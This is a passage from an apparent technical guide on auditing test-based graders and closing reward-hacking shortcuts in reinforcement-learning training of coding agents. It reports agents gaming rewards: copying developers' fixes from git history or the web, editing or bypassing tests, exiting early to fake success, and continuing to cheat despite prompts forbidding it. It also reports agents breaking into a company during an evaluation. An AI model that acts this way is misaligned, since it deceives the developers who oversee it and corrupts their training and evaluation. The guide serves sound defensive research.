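Erdil thinks a different failure is more common, in which the author has ordinary taste but the grader lets an agent easily score well with work that users would dislike. In the export task, a criterion might require the agent to consider privacy. An agent could meet it with a thoughtful paragraph about privacy in its summary and still leave out the permission check.

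A better judge would catch that, but a leading lab may not have one. Erdil argues that when the agent and the judge are about equally capable, the agent has the advantage, because an error can be anywhere in the work and the judge has to check all of it. Once training has improved the agent beyond the judge's ability to detect its errors, the easiest way to score higher is to fool the judge, and work that fools a capable model will often fool a person too. Labs behind the frontier can use another company's stronger model as the judge. He says extra thinking time helps with mathematics but does little for taste.

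The argument is plausible, but Mechanize offers no measurements to support it and has the same commercial interest here as in its price forecast.

Researchers have evidence from rubric training that even a weaker judge can help. In *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a 36-billion-parameter ByteDance model on 500 successful attempts at software tasks. In the standard version, they kept attempts that passed the tests. In the rubric version, the model proposed several next actions at each step, and a judge chose among them using four equally weighted criteria: following a sensible workflow, gaining useful information, planning from earlier findings and avoiding errors. The finished attempt still had to pass the tests.

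| Training data | Score on SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|
| Before this training | 28.0% |
| Attempts that passed the tests | 36.6% |
| The same, with a judge choosing among 3 actions | 39.3% |
| The same, with a judge choosing among 5 actions | 42.6% |

Two other versions, in which the judge compared longer stretches of work, scored 40.2% and 40.5%. All four rubric-trained models also made fewer avoidable errors, such as opening files that didn't exist. On 500 problems, chance can easily move a score by two points, so the gain from three actions could be noise, though the gain from five is less likely to be.

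The researchers then started from a stronger model, which solved 48.0% of the problems, while the judge could solve 43%. Training on attempts that passed the tests lowered the model's score to 46.8%, and adding the judge raised it to 50.6%. Huang and colleagues conclude that a judge needs to be good at checking work but doesn't have to be better than the model at doing it. However, they attribute the 1.2-point drop to normal fluctuation, and the 2.6-point gain over the starting score isn't much larger than that drop.

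Their judge was also given the developers' own fix, so it could favour actions that led towards the right files. This may explain much of the improvement, and Erdil's equally matched judge doesn't have that help. The model learned from a fixed set of 500 attempts, so it had no chance to adapt to the judge over thousands of rounds of reinforcement learning, which is where Mechanize expects the trouble. The rubric graded how the agent worked, and the final measure was again whether the code passed its tests, so the gains don't show that the model wrote better-designed code or asked better questions.

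## Auditing a grader before it is used

A grader can pass standard validation and still misjudge most of what an agent might write. To audit a grader, the builder runs it on more code changes whose correct scores they know, and then looks at real attempts.

| Check | Expected score | Error it finds | Error it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the reference solution | 1 | a broken environment, or tests that reject even the known fix | tests that reject other right fixes |
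| Run an empty or trivial change | 0 | tests that pass without a fix | tests that accept a more convincing wrong fix |
| Repeat those runs | the same every time | unstable tests | tests that are wrong every time |
| Solve the task without seeing the tests | 1 | requirements missing from the statement | loose tests, and missing details that the solver happens to guess |
| Write plausible wrong fixes | 0 | loose tests | wrong fixes that nobody thought to write |
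| Write different right fixes | 1 | tests tied to one design | right designs that nobody thought to write |
| Read rollouts that passed and failed | depends on the attempt | errors that current models run into | errors that only a later model will run into |

### Known answers and repeated runs

The reference solution should go through the same steps as a rollout. In *BEAM MODEL TECHNICAL REPORT*, Reflection describes submitting it as a patch and applying it in a separate grading environment, under the resource limits used in training. A task that works on the builder's machine may run out of time or memory under those limits.

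Even published tasks can fail this check. *Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind the Snowflake training runs described earlier, re-ran the tests of 21,099 tasks from the public datasets R2E-Gym, SWE-rebench V2 and Scale-SWE. In 1,652 tasks the reference solution didn't make the required tests pass, and in another 126 the patch wouldn't apply. A further 391 had no usable failing test, in some cases because the tests already passed on the old code. The team also set aside 310 tasks without a container image, 583 that it couldn't measure reliably and 176 whose test programs its tools couldn't inspect. The remaining 17,861 tasks passed standard validation.

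A trivial wrong change is worth trying as well as an empty one, because a grader can reject the empty change and still accept the trivial one. In one R2E-Gym task, the image library Pillow raises an error when a user tries to invert a black-and-white image. The only test for the bug calls the inversion function and ignores the result. An empty change scores 0 because the error remains, but a change that makes the function return the image untouched scores 1.

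*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a Xiaomi model, describes a check that requires the same test results across eight reruns. That is twice as many reference runs as CodeMidas uses, but a test that wrongly fails one time in twenty would still pass this check 66% of the time. A builder would need 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it fail at least once. Some failures also depend on how busy the machines are, so reruns on an idle machine will miss them. When Liu and colleagues retried a sample of failed reference runs with fewer sandboxes running at once, about one in five succeeded.

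### Solving the task blind

An auditor can check whether a task statement contains enough information by giving a solver only the statement and the repository. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a SWE-Gym task in which the issue says that one function should paginate its results. The tests also check for pagination in a second function, which the issue never mentions. Of 40 rollouts by a small model, 30 failed only the test of the second function. One careful engineer who hadn't seen the tests would have exposed the problem just as well.

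If a blind attempt fails, someone has to find out why, because the solver may have made a mistake. A task can also be flawed even when a blind attempt passes. Another SWE-Gym issue asks for a warning when users of the pandas library pass in raw JSON text. It doesn't give the wording, but the test requires the developers' own sentence. The small model still passed in two of eight attempts, probably because it had seen the pandas source code during pretraining. A newcomer to the project couldn't have guessed the sentence.

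### Writing wrong fixes on purpose

Liu and colleagues gave each of the 17,861 tasks to an agent running on Qwen3.8-27B, with access to the statement, the reference solution, the tests and a shell. The agent wrote the kind of wrong fixes a competent solver might produce from the issue alone, such as a fix for the reported case that ignores the general one. It scored these wrong fixes with the program that computes the reward in training. It also wrote correct fixes that differed from the reference.

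| Outcome of the audit | Tasks | Share of 17,861 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests accept a wrong fix | 5,351 | 30.0% |
| Tests reject a right fix | 3,143 | 17.6% |
| Tests check something other than the request | 885 | 5.0% |
| Reference solution doesn't properly fix the problem | 926 | 5.2% |
| Failed audit or failed rewrite | 56 | 0.3% |
| Kept, with a rewritten statement | 1,233 | 6.9% |
| Kept unchanged | 6,267 | 35.1% |

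One of the 5,351 tasks comes from Amaranth, a Python library for designing digital circuits. Python 3.11 renamed a class from `EnumMeta` to `EnumType`, and the issue asks Amaranth to do the same in its own enum module. The grader has 20 fail-to-pass tests and no pass-to-pass tests.

All 20 tests fail on the old code because the test file imports `EnumType` at the top, and Python can't run any test in a file whose imports fail. The agent added one line, `EnumType = EnumMeta`, which gives the old class a second name without renaming it. The import then works and all 20 tests pass, including the only assertion that uses the new name. A genuine rename also passes, so the tests aren't too strict, but in effect they check only that the name exists. Adding an assertion that the class reports its own name as `EnumType` would reject the alias.

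Some reviewers might accept the alias, since users could import the new name either way. The Pillow task above is a clearer case, because the fix that passes doesn't invert anything.

Loose tests were most common in Scale-SWE, at 35.5% of the tasks audited, compared with 28.1% in R2E-Gym and 21.8% in SWE-rebench V2. Scale-SWE's builders had a model write each task statement from the tests, so the statements usually mention whatever the tests check, and Liu and colleagues had to rewrite fewer of them. But writing statements this way does not make the tests reject wrong fixes.

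### What the 30% counts

The 30% is the share of tasks in which the agent found at least one wrong fix that passes, not the share of attempts that the graders wrongly accept. Suppose the graders for 30 of 100 tasks accept a wrong fix, all 100 tasks produce the same number of passing rollouts, and a tenth of the passing rollouts on those 30 tasks use a wrong fix. Then 3% of all passing rollouts are wrong. The share could be much higher if the wrong fix is the easiest one to write.

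Zhang and colleagues measured both shares on 512 SWE-Gym tasks they had already screened for tests that reject correct fixes. Of the 432 tasks with at least one passing patch, 224 (52%) accepted at least one wrong patch. Of the 1,854 distinct passing patches, each counted once however many rollouts produced it, 484 (26.1%) were wrong. They counted a patch as wrong only if two models rejected it and a script showed that it broke something that had worked, so the true figure is probably higher.

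The 30% figure has errors in both directions. The agent may have missed some holes, and the table lists another 307 tasks with loose tests under faulty reference solutions instead. The figure may also include tasks whose tests are sound, because the same model determined what counted as wrong and wrote the account of its own runs, and nobody repeated those runs independently. When Liu and colleagues later used the model to strengthen the tests of the 5,351 tasks, it reclassified 281 of them as not weak.

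### Writing different right fixes

According to one issue, the help text for Microsoft's Azure Linux agent leaves out one of the program's options. The auditing agent added the option to the text that the program prints and confirmed that it appeared. The fix scored 0 because the test requires the function to return the text rather than print it, a difference that users never see.

Zhang and colleagues checked SWE-Gym, one assertion at a time, for tests that reject correct fixes. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each read every assertion in the fail-to-pass tests. If either model thought an assertion might reject a correct fix, each wrote a fix that followed the issue statement but differed from the reference fix on that point, and ran the tests on it. Where the models disagreed or were unsure, they usually reviewed each other's fixes and debated. Of the 2,001 tasks, 1,091 (55%) had a test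 that rejected a reasonable fix. About half of these errors involved behaviour that wasn't requested in the issue. Unspecified interfaces, exact wording and arbitrary design choices each appeared in about a fifth.

The nearest figure from Liu and colleagues is about 25%, which combines tasks whose tests reject correct fixes with tasks whose statements needed rewriting. Part of the gap may come from differences between the datasets. But Liu and colleagues also stopped at the first fault they found in each task, so they never checked whether a task with loose tests had a complete statement. Zhang and colleagues investigated every assertion that either of two models flagged as doubtful. Error rates from different audits therefore aren't directly comparable.

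Some verdicts are also debatable. One issue reports that a medical-imaging library mishandles arrays with no dimensions, and it illustrates the cause with a plain integer. The test also checks an integer. One model labeled that check an extra requirement, while the other judged that a fix that ignored integers hadn't solved the problem.

Two of the researchers checked a sample without seeing the audit's verdicts. Both found the requirement missing for 33 of 45 suspect assertions, so the audit probably flags too many. It misses few errors, since a closer look at 79 randomly chosen tasks it had cleared found errors in only two.

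An audit might be able to skip most of the runs when looking for over-strict tests. Claude's first reading of the assertions matched the final verdict on 91% of tasks, and GPT's on 95%, although those readings also helped to determine the verdict. Reading is less reliable for spotting wrong patches that pass. Claude judged 705 of the 1,854 passing patches to be wrong and GPT judged 1,088, so a builder who relied on one model could get a very different answer depending on which one they chose.

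### Reading the attempts

Failed rollouts are most informative on tasks that a model never solves. In a sample of unmodified SWE-Gym tasks, Zhang and colleagues found at least one test that rejects correct fixes in 74% of the tasks their small model failed in all eight attempts, compared with 20% of the tasks it sometimes solved. A builder who assumes that a zero pass rate means a task is hard will often be wrong.

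Reflection has judges examine groups of attempts in which none succeeded and decide whether the task is hard, its statement is incomplete, the environment is broken or the grading is at fault. It also looks for identical or nearly identical patches with different scores, which can reveal instability too rare for a few reruns to catch.

Someone also needs to read the passing rollouts, because their scores don't show which ones are wrong. *MiMo-V2.6* describes using both the submitted patch and the log of the agent's work to see how the agent earned each reward. If 26% of passing patches are wrong, as in the SWE-Gym measurement, a reader who checks ten patches from ten different tasks has about a 95% chance of finding at least one wrong patch. Ten patches from a single task are less useful, because they may all share the same mistake.

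### The judges behind Beam

Reflection uses models to check its software tasks in several rounds. In the first round, model judges read the statement, the reference solution, the tests and the command that runs them, looking for leaked answers, missing attachments and commands that hide failures. Reflection rewrites descriptions that can be repaired and has them judged again.

A stricter review then covers three questions: whether a solver could work out every tested requirement, whether the tests enforce the request, and whether a trivial or incomplete solution could pass. The reviewing model doesn't see the reference solution, since the agent won't have it either. The model answers each question three times, and a single objection rejects the task. If each of the nine calls had an independent 5% chance of wrongly objecting, the review would reject 37% of sound tasks.

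Two more judges can run code. The *ambiguity judge* checks whether the statement justifies what the tests enforce. It searches the repository for anything that settles an apparent ambiguity. Where practical, it also writes an alternative solution to show that the tests reject reasonable work.

The *verifier-strength judge* checks whether the tests enforce the requested behaviour. It lists the requirements before it opens the tests, so that the tests can't influence the list. For each requirement, it checks whether breaking it would make a test fail. It then tries to get an incomplete or incorrect solution past the tests, using only what a solver could discover. Without that limit, success would prove little, because someone who has read the tests can nearly always write a program that passes them and does nothing else.

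Reflection discards any task that fails these checks. It does not report the judges' rejection rates, so they cannot be compared with the 58% of validated tasks that Liu and colleagues' audit removed.

### Repairing a task or dropping it

*Rewriting the statement* makes sense when the tests check behavior that users would notice but the statement omits. Cookiecutter, a tool that creates projects from templates, deleted existing files when a user's script failed. The issue describes only that case, but the tests also cover a failure in the template itself. Liu and colleagues' agent extended the statement to cover any failure after the tool has started writing files.

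Rewriting the task statement is the wrong fix when a test depends on a private design choice, because adding that choice would turn a request to fix a bug into a request to copy the developers' code. The researchers' agent therefore has to decide whether the tests are fair before it may change the statement. Sometimes a builder can loosen the test instead. In the pandas task, 15 attempts failed only the test that checks the warning, and 11 of them passed once the researchers stopped requiring specific wording.

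Fewer rewrites succeed when the checks are stricter. Liu and colleagues accepted 1,233 of 1,235, but no second model looked for leaked solutions. Zhang and colleagues had two models look for leaks, repeated the whole audit on each repaired task, and accepted 184 of 588 attempts. Even a good repair makes the task easier. On one task, adding one sentence with the required error message raised the small model's passes from none to seven out of eight. On another, the missing detail was the name of the function the test calls, which also shows the agent where to make the fix.

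*Strengthening the tests* leaves the statement unchanged. Liu and colleagues' agent did this for 4,909 of the 5,351 loose tasks, typically taking about 30 turns and adding around 30 lines of test code per task. Every new test had to follow from the issue or from behaviour the project had already made public. The final check, however, was again that the reference solution passes and the old code fails. The team later also required a known wrong fix to pass the old tests and fail the new ones, but has applied this requirement to only 20 tasks.

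New tests can also reject correct fixes. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports that the SWE-ABS team, which strengthened the tests of SWE-bench Verified, inspected all 500 tasks and found new tests tied to the reference solution in 53. The team revised or removed those tests. Zhang and colleagues guarded against the problem by keeping a new test only if it accepted every passing patch that they hadn't counted as wrong. This rule reduced coverage. They could strengthen only 143 of the 224 tasks that had accepted a wrong patch, and the new tests rejected 264 of the 484 wrong patches.

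*Dropping the task* takes no further work but can waste most of a dataset. Liu and colleagues kept 7,500 of their 21,099 tasks, or 36%. A lab that paid $1,000 per task and kept 42%, the share Liu and colleagues had left after standard validation, would pay about $2,400 per usable task. Dropping tasks also tends to leave those with fewer tests, because tasks with four or more fail-to-pass tests were more likely to have a faulty one in Zhang and colleagues' sample.

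Auditing a task with a model costs much less than the $200 to $2,000 that Barber and Denain report as the cost of a task. Zhang and colleagues estimate that it costs at least $1.30 per task, excluding GPT's agent runs. Human review costs more. For *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a repaired version of SWE-Bench Pro, 23 engineers spent 404 hours deciding which of an automated audit's warnings were right. That is about 38 minutes for each of the 642 tasks in the final set, or about $70 at the average of $111 an hour that Mercor pays its experts. The team also confirmed each repair by having someone solve the task again without seeing the tests.

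$70 is usually much less than the cost of replacing a bought task. If the task came free from GitHub, it may make more sense to drop it and audit another, unless it covers something rare. Both research teams got better models from audited tasks than from unaudited ones.

### Acceptance checklist

The numbers here are reasonable starting points, and nobody has tested them as thresholds.

1. In the training sandbox and under normal load, the reference solution scores 1 and the unchanged code scores 0 on all of eight runs.
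2. Someone who hasn't seen the tests or the reference solution has solved the task and scored 1.
3. At least three wrong fixes, written from the statement alone, score 0. One of them does almost nothing, and one handles only the reported example.
4. At least two right fixes with different designs score 1.
5. A reviewer has read several passing rollouts and, if there were none, several failures.
6. After any change to the statement or the tests, the task has gone through every check again.

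## Closing the shortcuts to a high score

An agent that passes the Amaranth task with a one-line alias has exploited a weak test, and adding one assertion would make the alias fail. But an agent that found the developers' fix in the sandbox and copied it would pass even the strictest test, because that fix is correct. It would get full marks without working out anything about the bug, and GRPO would make it more likely to look for an existing fix on the next task.

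Reward hacking means earning a high reward without doing the intended task. *One to More, More to One* (2026), a paper on training software agents, separates solution leakage, in which the agent recovers the published fix, from verifier exploitation, in which it changes or bypasses the tests so that a wrong solution passes. Training can also reward malformed commands if the harness repairs them, although the agent hasn't cheated in that case.

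### The fix in the repository

A full copy of a task's repository contains the developers' later commits, including the fix, so an agent can read them from the sandbox's disk even when the network is blocked.

Liu and colleagues left them in place while training a 9-billion-parameter model, and the share of rollouts that searched beyond the starting commit rose from about 5% at step 10 to 99% by step 200. The searches raised mean reward by about 0.30. Even at 5%, about a third of groups of eight rollouts would include at least one that searched (1 − 0.95^8 ≈ 0.34), so the algorithm had many chances to reinforce the behavior.

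To delete the later commits completely, Liu and colleagues detach the working copy from its branch, delete every branch and tag, remove the links to outside copies, clear git's record of earlier positions, and then purge the objects that nothing refers to any more. Any of these commands can fail without stopping the run, and in one earlier run the team discovered only after 240 training steps that the history was still there. They now check that no branches, tags or links remain.

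*AuraForge* (2026), a paper on security tasks for coding agents, describes a stricter approach that reduces each repository to a single commit. The *MiMo-V2.6* team keeps the history up to the starting commit, which lets an agent look up why the code is the way it is, as an engineer would.

Copies of the finished code can also survive outside git history. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on training across many environments, found the finished code on the main branch in 519 of 2,698 MiMo coding tasks. In SWE-smith, a dataset made by inserting bugs into working code, the bug was an uncommitted change, so an agent could use git to see it and undo it. *Maco-RL* (2026) found agents copying code from a build folder and a parallel source directory. Both are now deleted, along with installed copies of the project.

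The environment's messages can also leak the answer. This was the most widespread problem in *Avalon-M1*, where 60 environments returned some form of the reference solution to the agent, usually in feedback text, data attached to a tool's result, or an error message. A builder therefore has to check everything the agent receives as well as the files it can open.

### The fix on the network

One training run at Poolside, a company that trains coding models, gained about 20 points on SWE-bench Pro over a weekend and reached roughly 64%. The result was suspiciously good, with no similar jump on other benchmarks, and it led Poolside to discover that the agent had been reading the fixes in the repository's history (Adams, Patankar and Martin, 2026, *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*).

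The team removed that history, but a review of further attempts showed agents looking for the same projects on GitHub. With GitHub blocked, agents tried, not always successfully, to use web archives, another code-hosting site and package registries, which are public sites that distribute software libraries.

Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, measured the effect for Cursor, which makes a coding tool and its own model, Composer. An auditing model read 731 attempts at SWE-bench Pro by Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting (Max). The auditing model had no information about which attempts had passed. The agent had found the fix on the public web in 57% of the attempts and in the git history in 9%. It had retrieved the fix in 63% of the successful attempts.

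Cursor then replaced the history with a single commit and blocked all network access except package downloads. The last row shows a similar, smaller comparison that Liu and colleagues ran with Qwen3.8-27B.

| Model | Benchmark | Access open | Access closed | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 Max | SWE-bench Pro | 87.1% | 73.0% | 14.1 |
| Composer 2.5 | SWE-bench Pro | 74.7% | 54.0% | 20.7 |
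| Opus 4.8 Max | SWE-bench Multilingual | 91.2% | 82.0% | 9.1 |
| Composer 2.5 | SWE-bench Multilingual | 79.2% | 71.6% | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.5 (highest setting listed) | SWE-bench Multilingual | 77.8% | 74.4% | 3.4 |
| Opus 4.6 Max | SWE-bench Multilingual | 76.3% | 76.1% | 0.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 60 SWE-bench Pro trials | 65.0% | 50.0% | 15.0 |

The drop is much smaller than the share of copied fixes. If Opus 4.8 Max could not have solved any of the tasks where it copied the fix, its score would have fallen to about 32%. It scored 73.0%, which suggests that it could have solved around three quarters of those tasks without copying. In training, though, copying is harmful even on tasks the model could solve, because the reward reinforces looking for a fix to copy and the model gets no practice at debugging.

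Closing access also changes which model scores higher on SWE-bench Multilingual, where Composer 2.5 beats Opus 4.6 Max with access open but loses with access closed. Cursor prefers benchmarks built from private code and has one of its own, so it has some stake in this conclusion. But it reported that its own model had the largest drop on SWE-bench Pro.

The Qwen comparison is too small for its 15-point drop to mean much on its own. The transcripts are better evidence, because the agent used a shortcut, most often the git history, in 19 of the 39 successful attempts. After the researchers closed both routes, they found no shortcuts in the transcripts.

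### What closing the network costs

Nine tasks in SWE-bench Verified have tests that need a live website, so without a connection they time out whatever the agent submits. Liu and colleagues exclude these nine and eight more with other defects, which leaves 483 of the original 500. An agent that is offline also can't look up documentation, so some of the drop in the table may come from losing legitimate help.

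Poolside found that even blocking GitHub was awkward, because the software that sets up the agent and runs the tests also downloads libraries from there. Agents also have good reasons to visit GitHub, such as reading the source code of a library the project uses. Some tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 can't be done offline, including one that begins with downloading a video.

As a compromise, *Avalon-M1* leaves the network open during setup and restricts it before the agent's first command. Its rules can allow one part of a website and block another. Package registries need particular care because they may carry a later release of the project the agent is supposed to fix. *MiMo-V2.6* describes blocking such alternative versions, and Reflection's system can send package requests to a chosen snapshot of a registry.

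Network restrictions have to be enforced outside the sandbox, since an agent can change network settings inside it. Liu and colleagues also have each sandbox attempt a forbidden connection at startup. If the connection succeeds, the rollout ends before the agent can use it.

### Tests and scores the agent can change

If an agent shares a sandbox with its grader, it may be able to edit or delete the tests, or alter the program that runs them. *Avalon-M1* describes a test runner that read the reward from a file the agent could write to. In other environments in the same report, the agent could open the folder containing the hidden tests.

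The usual remedy is to take only the agent's code changes and grade them in a separate sandbox. *One to More, More to One* describes a system that extracts the patch, removes files that don't belong in it, starts a fresh sandbox from the original image, applies the patch, and only then adds and runs the held-out tests. Any other changes the agent made to its own sandbox don't affect the score.

A patch can still contain changes to test files. *AuraForge* discards edits to any file that the tests use. Reflection's *BEAM MODEL TECHNICAL REPORT* adds checks that reject unauthorised changes to test-selection settings and to how Python loads code. For its synthetic terminal tasks, Reflection originally ran the agent and the grader in the same environment, but separated them because sharing one made cheating too easy.

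Even in a fresh sandbox, the submitted code runs during the tests and can interfere with them. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) lists one known trick, in which the program exits early and reports success. A grader that checks only whether the test command succeeded would pass such a run. Liu and colleagues instead require every expected test to appear in the results file as passed, so a run that stops early scores zero.

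### Commands the harness repairs

To use a tool, a model writes text in a fixed format, and a parser turns it into a command. Many parsers tolerate small mistakes, such as a missing closing tag. This is useful to someone who just wants the work done, but in training, if the rollout passes its tests, GRPO reinforces the malformed text along with the rest of the rollout.

Liu and colleagues ran 13 malformed turns through four public training frameworks. Prime-RL still executed a command for 8 of them, slime and miles for 10 each, and SkyRL for 7 of the 10 that applied to its format. None of the frameworks reduced the reward. The parsers sometimes changed the command while repairing a turn. When a turn gave two values for the same setting, the parsers that accepted it kept the second value, so the command deleted a folder instead of listing its contents.

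To see how much this matters, the researchers trained a model repeatedly on 160 tasks that it could already solve some of the time:

| Treatment of malformed commands | Result |
|---|---|
| The harness lets them continue without a penalty | reward climbed to about 70%, then collapsed by the 11th pass through the tasks |
| End the rollout if the parsed command is invalid | reached 74.5%, then began to collapse at the 42nd pass |
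| Also check the model's text before parsing | held at around 80% without collapsing |

Fixing several unrelated faults in the training system later raised the last figure to about 96%, but the two weaker treatments still collapsed even with those fixes.

In their later runs, Liu and colleagues scored malformed rollouts −1 and honest failures 0. They compute each rollout's advantage by subtracting the group's mean score, without dividing by the standard deviation. In a group of eight with two passes, one malformed rollout and five honest failures, scoring the malformed rollout 0 would give it the same advantage as the honest failures, −0.25. Scoring it −1 lowers the group's mean to 0.125, so the malformed rollout's advantage is −1.125 and each honest failure's is −0.125. An agent that runs out of turns still gets 0, because it made a real attempt.

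In evaluation the same harness tells the model what was wrong with its command and lets it carry on.

### Finding the holes that remain

Preparation can't remove every shortcut. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) distinguishes leaks already in the environment from shortcuts that depend on how the agent chooses to look for information. In its review of agents' behaviour on software tasks, agents looked for an outside fix in about 7% of attempts, but those attempts succeeded only 1.7 percentage points more often than the baseline. Agents retrieved some form of the solution in 4.3% of attempts, and these succeeded 72% of the time, about 12 points above the baseline. Those tasks may have been easier, so retrieval may not explain the whole difference.

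Before training, a builder can have another agent look for ways to cheat on the tasks. *MiMo-V2.6* describes a "hack agent" that probes prepared environments for leaks. Reflection gave its own agent a list of known reward hacks and told it to get full marks with an incomplete or wrong solution. The company dropped every terminal task on which this agent managed to cheat.

Once training is under way, the transcripts need to be checked for cheating. Adams and colleagues have both people and models read them, and they log the agents' network requests to make this easier. Even with a full record, it can be hard to tell whether an agent cheated. In one Terminal-Bench task, an agent had to recreate a program that draws a realistic image, and it found a similar but not identical program on the web. Poolside didn't think it could dismiss this as cheating, because adapting earlier work is a normal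 part of software engineering.

Transcripts can also show why an agent looked for a shortcut. Jain describes a task based on a 2019 bug in jq, a program for processing data. The sandbox had a newer version of jq without the bug, so the agent concluded that somebody had already fixed it and went looking for the fix. Installing a version from before the fix would have removed the clue. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. METR investigated and concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the scorer worked.

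Automatic checks can cover far more attempts than people can read. *IQuest-Q1* (2026), a report on a model for command-line work, describes rules based on earlier cheating that block certain commands as the agent issues them. The researchers also exclude confirmed cases of cheating from the training data and flag suspicious ones for review. Reflection has a model judge inspect each submission that passes the tests, and gives zero to any that the judge considers a successful hack. But rules and judges work best on tricks that someone has already noticed, so Poolside also keeps reading samples.

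Telling the agent not to cheat takes almost no effort. Poolside added a sentence to its SWE-bench Pro prompts forbidding agents to copy from online solutions or other parts of the git project. In early tests, this reduced cheating but didn't stop it. *AuraForge* also prohibited retrieving the reference solution, but in 5,174 runs across 26 combinations of agent and model, agents still did so 16% of the time. For one model the figure was 40%.

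Prompts can also increase cheating. Jain found more attempts when the prompt told the model to keep working without stopping. A clear prohibition is still useful even if agents sometimes ignore it, because it defines what counts as cheating. Without one, an agent may be penalized for using information it had good reason to think was allowed.

### Comparing penalties, filtering and prompts

*Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* compares these responses in an environment with a deliberate loophole. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on LeetCode programming puzzles. The prompt named the function that would test the answer but didn't mention that the model could replace that function by defining its own. Before training, the model tried this in only 0.09% of attempts.

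The researchers trained the model with GRPO for 200 steps, with 16 attempts per puzzle, and repeated each version of the experiment three times. Without any intervention, cheating became more common than correct answers within about 80 to 100 steps. After training, the model passed only because of its own fake tests in 79% of attempts. In another 14%, it solved the puzzle but still replaced the tests.

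They then tried either penalizing rollouts that a detector had flagged as cheating or screening them, which means leaving them out of the update. With a perfect detector, cheating was about 0% with the penalty and 0.9% with screening, and the models solved more puzzles than one trained without the loophole.

Real detectors make mistakes, so the researchers also tested weaker ones:

- With a simulated detector that was right 90% of the time, the penalty left an average of 15% cheating, because one run in three learned the trick.
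- A probe, which is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, was right only about 80% of the time during training. With the penalty it still kept cheating at 0%, but with screening one run in three learned to cheat.
- A model judge was right about half the time. It caught roughly 85–95% of the cheating but also flagged a lot of honest work. The penalty still gave some protection, while two of the three screening runs learned to cheat. Under both responses, the models became noticeably worse at the puzzles than with the better detectors.

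Overall, penalties suppressed cheating better than screening did, but they did more damage to honest learning. At the same detector accuracy, models trained with screening scored 2.3 percentage points higher on the puzzles than models trained with penalties. Results varied so much between repeats that a single run could easily have led to the wrong conclusion.

The failure of the 90% detector comes down to arithmetic. A correct answer earned 3.0, and following the required format earned another 0.5. The penalty was 3.0, so a detected cheat received 0.5, the same as an honest wrong answer, and an undetected one received 3.5. If the detector misses one cheat in ten, cheating earns 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8 on average, so it still pays better than failing honestly. In general, if the detector catches a fraction *c* of the cheating, the penalty *P* has to satisfy

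3.5 − cP < 0.5, or P > 3 / c

When *c* is 0.9, the penalty needs to be above 3.33. The researchers suggest 4.0, but a larger penalty does more harm when the detector flags honest work.

A lab has the same problem if it uses rewards of 1 and 0 and gives detected cheats a 0. An honest failure also gets 0, so cheating earns a higher average reward than failing honestly unless the judge catches every cheat. If detected cheats got −1 instead, cheating would average less than an honest failure once the judge caught more than half of the cheats.

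Screening can also fail when the detector flags most of a batch, because few rollouts remain and the cheats it missed may be most of what is left to reinforce. In one run with the model judge, the answers also grew to more than 1,000 tokens, and the judge was much less accurate on long answers. Across the runs where the model learned to cheat, the detectors' accuracy fell by about 16 points between the start and end of training. The researchers had too few runs to be sure that the models had learned to evade detection, but a builder should still recheck a detector against hand-labelled rollouts throughout training.

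The researchers also tried inoculation prompting, in which the prompt encourages the cheating during training and the researchers remove that instruction afterwards. The idea is that the model will connect the behaviour with the instruction and stop when the instruction is gone. Some runs did end with little cheating, but others learned the trick almost completely, and the prompt that protected best also hurt the model's puzzle-solving most. (Other researchers use the method for a different purpose, to keep cheating from spreading to other behaviour.)

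These results come from a small model and a single known loophole on short puzzles. The researchers built their perfect detector by running the real tests, which identified every cheat. A lab training on old GitHub issues can't do this, because a copied fix passes the real tests. It has to judge whether the agent cheated from the record of how it worked.

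## What grader errors do to the trained model

No audit catches every bad test, so some wrong scores will reach the training algorithm. Measurements of the damage seem to conflict. Some researchers reversed a fifth of the scores and still trained a model that performed almost as well, while others ruined a model with a grader that was rarely wrong when training began.

### How random errors weaken the signal

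A grader's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct attempts it accepts, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong attempts it accepts. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, combine the two in one number:

J = TPR − FPR

A perfect grader has a J of 1. Now suppose that a share *s* of the model's attempts at a task are correct, and that the grader errs at random, so its chance of a mistake depends only on whether the attempt is right. Correct attempts then earn TPR on average, wrong ones earn FPR, and the average over all attempts is s × TPR + (1 − s) × FPR. Subtracting that overall average gives the average advantage of each kind of attempt, before any division by the standard deviation:

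correct attempts: TPR − [s × TPR + (1 − s) × FPR] = (1 − s) × J

wrong attempts: FPR − [s × TPR + (1 − s) × FPR] = −s × J

With a perfect grader these would be 1 − s and −s, so random errors multiply both by J. If a quarter of the password fixes are correct, a perfect grader gives the correct ones +0.75 on average and the wrong ones −0.25. A grader with a J of 0.5 gives them +0.375 and −0.125.

When J is 0, the grader accepts correct and wrong attempts equally often, so both averages are zero and the updates don't move the model in any consistent direction. When J is below 0, wrong attempts receive more reward on average than correct ones, and training makes the model worse.

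Rad and colleagues conclude that random grader errors affect how fast a model learns but not its final performance, as long as J is positive. They estimate that a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of training steps needed. Their equations suggest that the slowdown can be much greater late in training. Without false negatives, the model's error rate eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/t², where t is the number of steps, but any false negatives slow this to 1/t. Cutting the error rate to a hundredth would then take 100 times as many steps instead of 10 times as many.

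*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, points out that dividing by the standard deviation also changes the result. Take a grader with a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 5%, which has a J of 0.9. In a large group on a task that the model solves half the time, the gap between the average advantages of correct and wrong attempts falls from 2.00 to 1.80, which is 90% of its original size and matches J. On a task that the model solves 3% of the time, the gap falls from 5.86 to 3.38, or 58% of its original size. The drop is larger because false passes increase the standard deviation of the rewards in that group, and the formula divides by it.

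### Hard tasks and false passes

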